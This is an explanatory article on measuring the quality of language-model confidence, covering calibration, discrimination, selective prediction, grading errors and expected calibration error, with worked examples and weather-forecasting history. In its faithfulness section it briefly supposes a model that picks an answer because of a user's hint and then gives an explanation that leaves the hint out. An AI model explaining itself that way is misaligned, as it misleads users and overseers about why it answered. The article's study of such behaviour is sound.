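# Measuring the quality of model confidence: selective prediction, calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

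## What a confidence signal is and what it can be good at

A confidence signal is any number that accompanies a language model's answer and that people read as the likelihood that the answer is right, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers use these numbers to decide which answers to show, which to send to a human reviewer and when the model should decline to answer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) gives the example of clinical triage. If a model has low confidence mostly in its wrong answers, staff can set those cases aside for a clinician. Staff can't find the errors this way when an equally accurate model is highly confident in every answer, so a life-threatening case can wait in the queue behind a routine one.

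Evaluators test a confidence signal by comparing it with a reference, most often a correctness label that marks each answer as right or wrong. But some questions about confidence don't depend on whether the answer is right, and a signal that does well on one comparison can do badly on another.

### Where the numbers come from

**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can use the largest of the probabilities for the letters A to D as the confidence. Eusebi and colleagues use this "maximum softmax probability" as their baseline because it requires no computation beyond producing the answer. Confidence is harder to measure for free text because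 the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording is not the probability of the claim. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes one way to handle this, which is to ask the model whether an answer is true or false and use the probability of "true".

**Stated confidence.** An evaluator who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask the model how confident it is. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) points out that many companies do not publish these probabilities. It prompts the model several times for a number from 0 to 100 and nothing else, then averages the replies. A model can also express its confidence in words ("probably", "I'm not sure, but"), which the evaluator then has to convert into a number.

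**Agreement among samples.** Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If eight of ten runs produce "Honolulu" and two produce "Chicago", the confidence in Honolulu is 0.8. Semantic entropy refines this for free text by grouping the samples by meaning and computing −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. With natural logarithms, the eight-to-two split gives 0.50, an even split between two groups gives 0.69 and full agreement gives 0, so a low value means high confidence.

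A confidence score based on agreement between a model's answers depends on which answers count as having the same meaning. The original version of semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each implies the other. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, object that this puts "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" in separate groups and lowers confidence for no good reason, so they count contradictions instead. Agreement can also mislead because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) mentions checking agreement across different models as one response, since they often make different mistakes.

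A **probe** is a small classifier, often linear, trained on a model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes while producing an answer. Training one requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples, and the choice of label determines what the probe measures. Eusebi and colleagues train theirs to predict whether the answer is wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, train theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers will disagree, and they warn against interpreting the result as evidence that the model knows it is right.

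Each kind has many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use consistency and 4 use stated confidence. The same name can refer to different computations, so comparing results across papers requires checking how each score was computed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for something other than the maximum softmax probability above. The model expresses its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for the midpoint of a tenth, and the score is the average of the ten midpoints weighted by the probability of each digit. A model with probability 0.7 on the digit 9 and 0.3 on the digit 5 gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83. The same paper's "self-consistency" score is the mean stated confidence of the samples that back the majority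 answer, whereas other researchers would report the share of samples that back it.

These signals can agree poorly with one another, although researchers often treat them as measures of one underlying quantity. Ghosh and colleagues compared them in five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). Raw stated confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of only 0.086. Stated confidence was also inconsistent across answer formats. The researchers asked for it as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in about a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass. Sample agreement and the probe did agree moderately, partly because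 the probe was trained to predict sample disagreement.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, while probes on the same questions carried information about correctness. All of these models are small, and larger ones may well do better. Still, each signal needs to be tested separately, because a good result for one is not evidence about another.

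### Five things to want from confidence

An evaluator may want any of five properties. Each amounts to a question plus something to check the answer against.

| Property | Question | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Of the answers with confidence near 0.8, are about 80% right? | Correctness |
| Discrimination | Do right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones? | Correctness |
| Selective prediction | If the model answers only above some threshold, how many questions does it answer, and how many of those answers are wrong? | Correctness |
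| Faithful calibration | Does the model sound as sure as it is? | Internal confidence |
| Explanation faithfulness | Does the explanation reflect what determined the answer? | The model's decision process |

Calibration, discrimination and selective prediction all use the same grades, which makes them easy to confuse. Calibration depends on the numerical values of the confidences, while discrimination depends only on their order, so halving every confidence changes calibration but not discrimination. Selective prediction depends on the order and on the model's accuracy, because a model that is right 98% of the time makes few errors at any threshold, even with a worthless confidence signal.

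Neither kind of faithfulness can be checked against a reference as reliable as the grade on an answer. Evaluators can't observe a model's internal confidence directly, so they estimate it from token probabilities, hidden states or repeated samples. Agreement between samples can therefore be the signal being tested in one experiment and the reference in another. The model's decision process is even harder to observe.

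### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Papers on confidence and papers on explanations both use the word "faithfulness", for different things.

Faithful calibration is the match between how sure a model sounds and how confident it is internally. Yona and colleagues compare the decisiveness of an assertion, meaning the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone, with the model's internal confidence (which they call "intrinsic"), estimated from 20 further samples. Whether the assertion is true does not affect the comparison. They imagine a model that is very confident of a falsehood it absorbed from conspiracy channels in its training data. If the model asserts the falsehood without hedging, it is faithful but badly calibrated against the facts. A heavy hedge would fit the facts better but misrepresent the model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably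 Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also distinguishes faithful calibration from calibration against correctness, and *MetaFaith* (2025) scores the two separately and then checks how strongly they correlate.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the model's actual reasons for its answer. Suppose a user hints that the answer to a chemistry question is C, the model picks C because of the hint, and its explanation mentions only chemistry. That explanation is unfaithful, even if C is correct and the model's stated confidence of 0.9 exactly matches its internal confidence. A model could also describe its reasons accurately while sounding far more confident than it is. Since neither property implies the other by definition, experiments are needed to find out whether models that explain their answers faithfully also report their internal confidence faithfully.

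### Ten answers, two signals

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and two signals give its confidence in each answer. Signal A is 0.60 every time. Signal B runs from 1.00 down to 0.91.

| Answer | Grade | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.96 |
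| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Which signal is better depends on the use. Signal A is better for a manager who wants to know how many errors to expect in the batch, because it implies four, the correct number. Signal B has a mean of 0.955, which implies that fewer than one answer in ten is wrong.

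Now suppose the manager has a reviewer with time to check three answers. The three answers with the lowest confidence under signal B are all wrong, so checking them leaves one error among the other seven. Signal A doesn't help the reviewer choose which answers to check, and checking three at random would catch 1.2 errors on average.

Eusebi and colleagues make the general point that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy can have a calibration error of zero and still be useless for deciding when to abstain. Something close to signal A also appears in real data. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three of their signals, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sample agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but also about half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, which adjusts the values using graded examples, stated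 confidence was mostly near the overall share of right answers, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never exceeded 0.5.

### Two older traditions

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before language models existed. Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that the explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts has roots earlier than W. E. Cooke's 1906 work, which historians used to credit as the first. By 1920, Cleve Hallenbeck was writing about rain forecasts in percentages.

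Once forecasters gave probabilities, somebody had to score them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that a bad scoring system would tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. His remedy was the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, now known as the Brier score. His illustration also has ten cases, with rain on three of them. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better, and a forecast of 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so both figures are twice what the usual formula gives today.)

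In a longer series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that rain became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, but that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Such an adjustment would also help signal B, but none could help signal A. Brier also cautioned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, since the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1.

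Sanders (1963) expressed the distinction by dividing forecasting into sorting, in which the forecaster groups occasions into classes from less to more likely, and labelling, in which each class gets a probability. The Brier score is the sum of a measure of each. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives a deliberately absurd example of perfect sorting, in which an analyst uses only even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4, etc.) for days when the Dow Jones rises and only odd tenths for all other days. The labels make no sense as probabilities, but anyone who knew the code could predict every rise. Discrimination, as defined in the table above, is stricter than sorting because it requires the higher numbers to go to the right answers. Yates also complained that research concentrated on calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities.

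Murphy and Epstein (1967) had already argued that the choice of measure depends on purpose, using an artificial example in which different measures appear to contradict each other. Meteorologists also had the data to study such questions. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the resulting collection of evaluated forecasts as unique in size. Murphy also anticipated faithful calibration in his 1993 essay "What is a good forecast?", which NOAA's *References for verification* lists alongside Brier's paper. He argued that a forecast should agree with the forecaster's own judgement as well as with the weather.

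The other tradition comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. Answering with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the machine should answer whenever p is above 0.8. This only works if p is the actual probability of being right, so the confidence signal must be calibrated as well as rank answers well.

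El-Yaniv and Wiener took up the idea in 2010 as selective classification. They studied an idealised setting in which, according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), the data contain no noise and the true predictor is among those the learner can choose. Drawing on this line of work, the 2025 paper defines a selective classifier as a function h that produces answers and a function g that gives each one a score. The system returns h(x) if g(x) reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The score need not be a probability. If an evaluator chooses the threshold to fix coverage, the share of questions the system answers, only the order of the scores matters. At 40% coverage, signal B lets through the first four answers, all of them right, and it would let through the same four if their confidences ran from 0.47 to 0.50.

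## Choosing test questions and grading the answers

Results for calibration, discrimination and selective prediction depend on which questions the evaluator asks and how they grade the answers. The test set needs enough questions that the model gets wrong, a spread of difficulty and reliable grades.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, shows most clearly why a test needs wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten-answer example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. Signal B orders 22 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.92. If the model had answered all ten correctly, there would be no pairs to compare. A model that gets almost everything wrong causes a similar problem, because there are few right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

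A good score on questions of mixed difficulty may show only that the confidence signal can tell easy questions from hard ones. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with difficulty spread evenly from trivial to impossible, and ten answers to each. One of their signals gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance of answering that question correctly. It had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost no calibration error. Questions that are too hard for the model make confidence methods harder to tell apart. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCQA-Eval*, found smaller differences between methods on medical exam questions than on simple commonsense ones, and they recommend matching the difficulty to the model.

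### Datasets in current use

| Dataset | Contents | Used to test | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small images in 100 classes | Calibration and selective prediction in image classifiers | Tiny images, unlike most real inputs |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | The same, at larger scale | One label per image, even if it shows several objects |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | Tissue images for cancer detection | Confidence on images from a new hospital | Needs results from the original hospitals for comparison |
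| MMLU | Four-option questions in 57 subjects | Confidence from option probabilities | Few errors left for leading models |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions with up to ten options | The same, with fewer lucky guesses | Results depend on how much the model reasons first |
| TriviaQA | Trivia with short free-text answers | Discrimination and abstention | Answer keys omit some valid wordings |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, written to be hard | Stated confidence and abstention | Much easier with web search |
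| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Calibration error beside accuracy | Disputed answer keys |
| AbstentionBench | Questions with, for example, missing information or false premises | Whether the model declines to answer | Needs answerable questions too, or constant refusal looks perfect |

Leading models now get more than 90% of MMLU right, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A model with 92% accuracy would still get about 1,100 of the roughly 14,000 test questions wrong. That is enough errors to compare confidence signals on the whole set, but it averages only about 20 per subject.

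Models make far more errors on Humanity's Last Exam, which the same paper introduces. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026. The most accurate model in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 46% right and made over 1,300 errors, though models released since then may make fewer. Scale Labs ranks models on its leaderboard by accuracy and also calculates a calibration error from the confidence they state. Gemini's was 51%, the same as for a model that always claimed 97% confidence and was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate, at 44%, but had a lower calibration error of 38%.

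Some of that error may come from the answer key, because a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the benchmark's team partially replicated the finding and later launched a version that it updates regularly.

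Smaller models still make plenty of errors on TriviaQA. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. When told that it could abstain, the model answered 79% of them, and 43% of its answers failed exact matching against the key. Larger models will make fewer errors on TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. It makes sense to count the errors on a few hundred questions before committing to a dataset.

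For faithful calibration, repeated samples matter more than an answer key, and tests of explanations often need altered versions of each question.

### How grading errors change the result

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but free text is not. Exact matching compares the answer with a list of accepted strings after tidying up details such as capital letters. It tends to be too strict. Terven and colleagues had a reviewer check 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, and the reviewer judged 40 responses correct that exact matching had failed. All 64 that exact matching had passed were indeed correct. (The sample deliberately covered different types of response, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the overall error rate.)

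A more lenient method gives partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common, in the same order. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1. Only one of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.29. This answer would pass with a pass mark of 0.1 and fail with one of 0.5, and researchers have used both.

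The pass mark can change which confidence method ranks first. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score answers and compared six methods based on the answering model's internals. The probability of the whole answer ranked third with a pass mark of 0.5, fifth with 0.7 and first with 0.9.

For example, if the grader wrongly fails answer 7 of the ten, which has low confidence under signal B, that signal's AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.96. If the grader instead wrongly fails answer 1, which has the highest confidence, AUROC falls to 0.72. Signal A has the same confidence for every answer, so its AUROC stays at 0.5 in both cases. But either error makes signal A's calibration look worse, because measured accuracy drops to 0.5 while its confidence is still 0.6.

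**Random errors.** If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with confidence, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that flips each grade with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of grades flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true 0.70 becomes 0.66. The better method still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

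This formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Grading errors lower the measured AUROC more when the model is very accurate. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the grader makes random mistakes on 5% of both right and wrong answers. The grader marks 45 right answers as wrong and 5 wrong answers as right, so nearly a third of the 140 answers marked wrong are actually right. A true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.70, compared with 0.77 if half the answers were wrong. This is another reason to avoid datasets on which the model gets almost every question right.

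**Errors related to length.** If a grader's mistakes correlate with a confidence signal, the evaluation can rank confidence methods in the wrong order, however large the test set. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that answer length can produce this correlation. Many confidence methods depend on length. For example, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if every token has probability 0.95, a 3-token answer gets 0.86 and a 20-token answer gets 0.36. Word-overlap grading also penalises long answers, as the Paris example shows. A long but correct answer can therefore get both low confidence and a failing grade, and the evaluation wrongly counts this as the confidence method detecting an error.

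Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders on four models and four datasets, using answer length as a baseline. Length was competitive with the confidence methods when the graders used word overlap or text embeddings, but ranked last when language models did the grading.

To test which graders were reliable, the researchers collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers. The two model-based graders agreed best with these judgements: Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to compare the answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall, which ignores extra words, came next. The researchers recommend model graders, provided they are first checked against human grades on the same task. They also warn against using the same model to grade answers and to produce confidence estimates, since its mistakes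 could then affect both.

**Choosing and combining model graders.** Model graders can disagree with one another, and the same grader can give a different verdict when asked again. Researchers can therefore choose a grader that makes their method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that confidence based on the least likely token in the answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases when they averaged over several model graders, but in 50% when they picked the most favourable grader. Evaluators should therefore choose the grader before they see the results.

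Their remedy is to calculate AUROC separately with each of several graders and prompts, then take the mean. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, giving a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08, as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four graders roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share. Where the task allows it, an exact check, such as running unit tests on generated code, avoids the problem.

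### Multiple-choice items with gold labels

Liu and colleagues propose avoiding graders by using multiple-choice questions. They remove the options and ask each question as an open one. Then they insert each option in turn as if the model had written it, and calculate the confidence for that answer. The answer key already shows which option is correct, so no grader is needed. For the question "Climate is generally described in terms of what?", a good method should assign higher confidence to "local weather conditions" than to "sand".

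Methods that use token probabilities work directly on the inserted text. For methods based on agreement, the evaluator samples answers from the model as usual and measures how similar each option is to those answers.

On QASC, a science dataset with eight options per question, the results were close to those from grading by GPT-4o mini with a pass mark of 0.9. The six internal methods ranked in the same order, and only two neighbours swapped places among the six agreement-based methods. The similarity is reassuring, but nobody knows whether 0.9 was the right pass mark. This approach also saved about two and a half hours of grading.

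The main drawback is that the model did not write the answers. "Sand" may be much easier to reject than the model's own plausible mistakes, and a probe trained on the model's own answers may do worse on inserted ones. The method also can't test measures such as semantic entropy, which give one value for the whole question. Calibration is also a problem, because one in eight answers is right however good the model is. Liu and colleagues present the method as a supplement to ordinary testing, and it is most useful for checking whether a ranking of methods depends on the grader.

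### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A confidence signal should not change when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. It usually should change when the answer means something different. Xia and colleagues turned this into three tests, none of which requires knowing the right answer:

- **Robustness:** ask the same question with ten differently worded instructions, keep the answers that mean the same as the first one, and take the standard deviation of their confidences. The score is 1 minus the average over all questions.
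- **Stability:** sample ten answers with one prompt and do the same for the largest group of answers with the same meaning.
- **Sensitivity:** compare the largest group with the smallest. The score is the average difference in confidence between answers from the two groups, minus the average difference within the largest group, ignoring the sign.

For example, suppose eight of ten sampled answers are "Honolulu" and the other two are "Chicago". If the confidence is 0.80 for every "Honolulu" and 0.30 for every "Chicago", stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.50. If the confidence is 0.80 for all ten answers, stability is still 1 but sensitivity is 0.

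Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models. On SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about both famous and obscure things), every method averaged at least 0.89 for robustness and stability, but none got above 0.25 for sensitivity. One probe reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers. Its sensitivity was 0.00 on both datasets, but on PopQA its AUROC was 0.82 and its calibration error was only 0.08. An evaluator who looked only at these standard measures would think it was a good signal. It may well be good enough to decide which questions to send to a person, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

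High robustness and stability mean little by themselves, since signal A would get a perfect score on both. Sensitivity ignores direction, so a method that is more confident in the wrong answer can score as well as one more confident in the right answer. It also penalizes equal confidence in two different answers, even though a model that is equally likely to give either should have the same confidence in both. The tests leave out agreement-based confidence and rely on GPT-4o to decide which answers mean the same thing.

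### Sample size, subgroups and shifted data

A test with many questions can still give imprecise results if either right or wrong answers are rare. AUROC can be calculated by finding, for each wrong answer, the share of right answers with higher confidence, then averaging those shares. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right, there are only 20 shares to average. If they have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the estimate. With 200 wrong answers and the same standard deviation, it would extend about 0.04.

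Selective prediction has a similar problem at high thresholds, where few answers remain. In the experiments by Terven and colleagues, one filter answered only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions at a threshold of 0.85. Both answers were right, so its error rate was 0%. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, it gave one answer, which was wrong, so its error rate was 100%. Both rates are based on too few answers to be reliable. Even a filter that is wrong half the time would get two out of two right in a quarter of cases. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis of selective classifiers includes a term for sampling noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

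The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for most of these measures. To compare two signals on 2,000 questions, the evaluator picks 2,000 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the signals on that sample. After 10,000 samples, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. The evaluator must use the same samples for both signals, so that an unusually hard sample affects both. If each question has several answers or prompts, they must stay together when questions are sampled, because answers to the same question are not independent evidence.

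Terven and colleagues used this method to compare the model's own calibrated confidence with a separately trained answer selector. They also resampled the three training runs and used 99% intervals to allow for five planned comparisons. On a scale that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, the selector scored 0.018 points per question higher (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026). Correcting the grades that the reviewer had overturned barely changed the difference. A bootstrap doesn't account for grading errors by itself, and it fails when there are very few answers. For example, if there are only two answers and both are right, every resample has an error rate of zero.

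Overall results can also hide differences between groups. Suppose answers 1 to 5 in the running example are about cardiology and answers 6 to 10 are about neurology. Signal A's confidence of 0.60 matches overall accuracy, but the model gets 80% of the cardiology questions right and 40% of the neurology ones. The signal is therefore 0.20 too low for cardiology and 0.20 too high for neurology. Signal B ranks the answers perfectly within each group, and both of its ranking mistakes come from comparing a cardiology answer with neurology ones. Because each group has fewer errors than the whole set, evaluators should choose the important groups in advance and collect enough questions for each.

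Data from a new source need their own results for the same reason. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted images and on tissue images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the corruption worsened, selective accuracy fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. Terven and colleagues saw a similar problem with text when they calibrated a model's confidence on TriviaQA and applied the same calibration to NQ-Open. Across their two main thresholds, 23% of accepted answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 64% were wrong on NQ-Open.

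## Measuring calibration

A confidence signal is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of right answers equals the confidence:

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Evaluators can't check calibration directly, because many confidence signals take so many different values that few answers share the same one. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) get around this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. Most researchers still use this method.

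### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated signal follows the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it and an underconfident one rises above it. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, stayed close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but fell well below it.

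A reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so it needs a histogram of the confidences beside it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) also advises plotting each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its centre, which can be misleading if the answers cluster at one end. Error bars help too. In a bin of 25 answers with 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, so a point 0.08 from the diagonal may be there by chance.

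Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. With ten bins of equal width, all of signal A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. All of signal B's answers fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.955 and accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.355.

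Signal A therefore gets a perfect score without distinguishing between any two answers. High accuracy makes a low ECE even easier to get. A model that is right 98% of the time and always assigns 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can look deceptively good when most answers are right.

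ECE also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of frontier models, therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy. This signed gap is +0.355 for signal B, where the plus sign means overconfidence. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions.

### Where ECE goes wrong

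ECE depends on the choice of bins. Signal B's ECE is 0.355 with either 10 or 20 equal-width bins, 0.367 with 50, and 0.389 with 100, which puts each answer in its own bin. The ECE of stated confidence is especially sensitive to this choice because models use so few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's confidence in its answers to MMLU questions clusters at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that ECE differs by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. The treatment of bin boundaries can also matter. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge in each bin, so with 10 bins a confidence of 0.90 goes into the bin below the top one. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) includes the lower edge instead, which puts the same answer in the top bin.

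Changing the bins doesn't necessarily change which signal looks best. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applied five binning rules to the confidences of a model called Laya and to two recalibrated versions of them. The calibration error of the original confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but the three versions ranked in the same order under every rule. The gaps between them were less stable, and the better recalibration's error was lower than the other's by 0.031 with five equal-width bins but by 0.014 with ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions.

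Reliability diagrams can be more sensitive to the number of bins than ECE is, at least with little data. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams looked very different.

Wide bins can also make calibration look better than it is, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 100 answers. Fifty have a confidence of 0.72, and 46 of those are right (92%). The other fifty have a confidence of 0.78, and 29 of those are right (58%). The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so it adds nothing to ECE, even though the confidence in each group is off by 0.20.

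Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can lower the true calibration error but never raise it. They also measured the effect on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, using a classifier that they had already recalibrated. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They used the root mean square of the gaps, and found the same pattern with ECE.)

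Small samples, by contrast, raise ECE. Accuracy in a bin varies by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, chance gaps don't cancel across bins. For a perfectly calibrated signal with a confidence of 0.8, the average gap is about 0.10 in a bin of 10 answers and about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. Adding bins therefore reduces cancellation within each bin but increases noise, because each bin has fewer answers. An ECE of 0.05 could reflect miscalibration or mostly chance, depending on how many answers were used to calculate it.

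Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in confidence can also make ECE jump. Suppose signal A changed to 0.599 for right answers and 0.601 for wrong ones. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.6 now separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and ECE jumps from 0 to 0.481. With three bins, all the answers share a bin and ECE is 0.0002. Such jumps can also happen without binning. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, show that the exact calibration error of a constant 0.75 forecast can go from 0 to about 3/8 after an equally tiny change.

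### Calibrating one answer or all the options

ECE as defined above measures only top-label calibration, also called confidence calibration, which concerns the probability of the answer the model chose. A multiple-choice model also gives probabilities to the options it rejected, and those can be miscalibrated even when the top one is well calibrated. Kumar and colleagues imagine a medical system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. Suppose it gives the same probabilities for 100 patients, of whom 50 have a benign tumour, 30 have the aggressive cancer and 20 have something else. The system's top-label calibration is perfect, but the cancer is three times as common as it predicted.

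Lane describes two stricter standards. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each option to match how often that option is correct. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole set of probabilities to be right at once. Both are hard to test when there are many options. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) argues that they are unnecessary for uses that need only one confidence value per answer, such as deciding when to abstain. That seems right for most question answering, but not for the medical system, where a doctor might order a test because of the 10%. Free text usually has no list of options to check, so evaluators test only the confidence in the answer given.

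### Better estimators, and what researchers use

The simplest fix is to choose the boundaries so that every bin contains the same number of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that these equal-mass bins give less biased estimates than equal-width ones. The paper also compares several other corrections, including a "sweep" that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next.

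A debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts the error expected from chance. It uses squared gaps because the effect of chance on them is easy to calculate. In a bin of n answers with accuracy a, chance adds about a(1 − a)/(n − 1) to the squared gap. Suppose 36 of 50 answers are right and mean confidence is 0.80. The gap is 0.08, and its square is 0.0064. Chance accounts for about 0.72 × 0.28 / 49 = 0.0041 of that, which leaves 0.0023, equivalent to a gap of 0.048. Kumar and colleagues prove that this method needs far fewer graded answers when there are many bins. The method doesn't help with gaps that cancel inside a bin.

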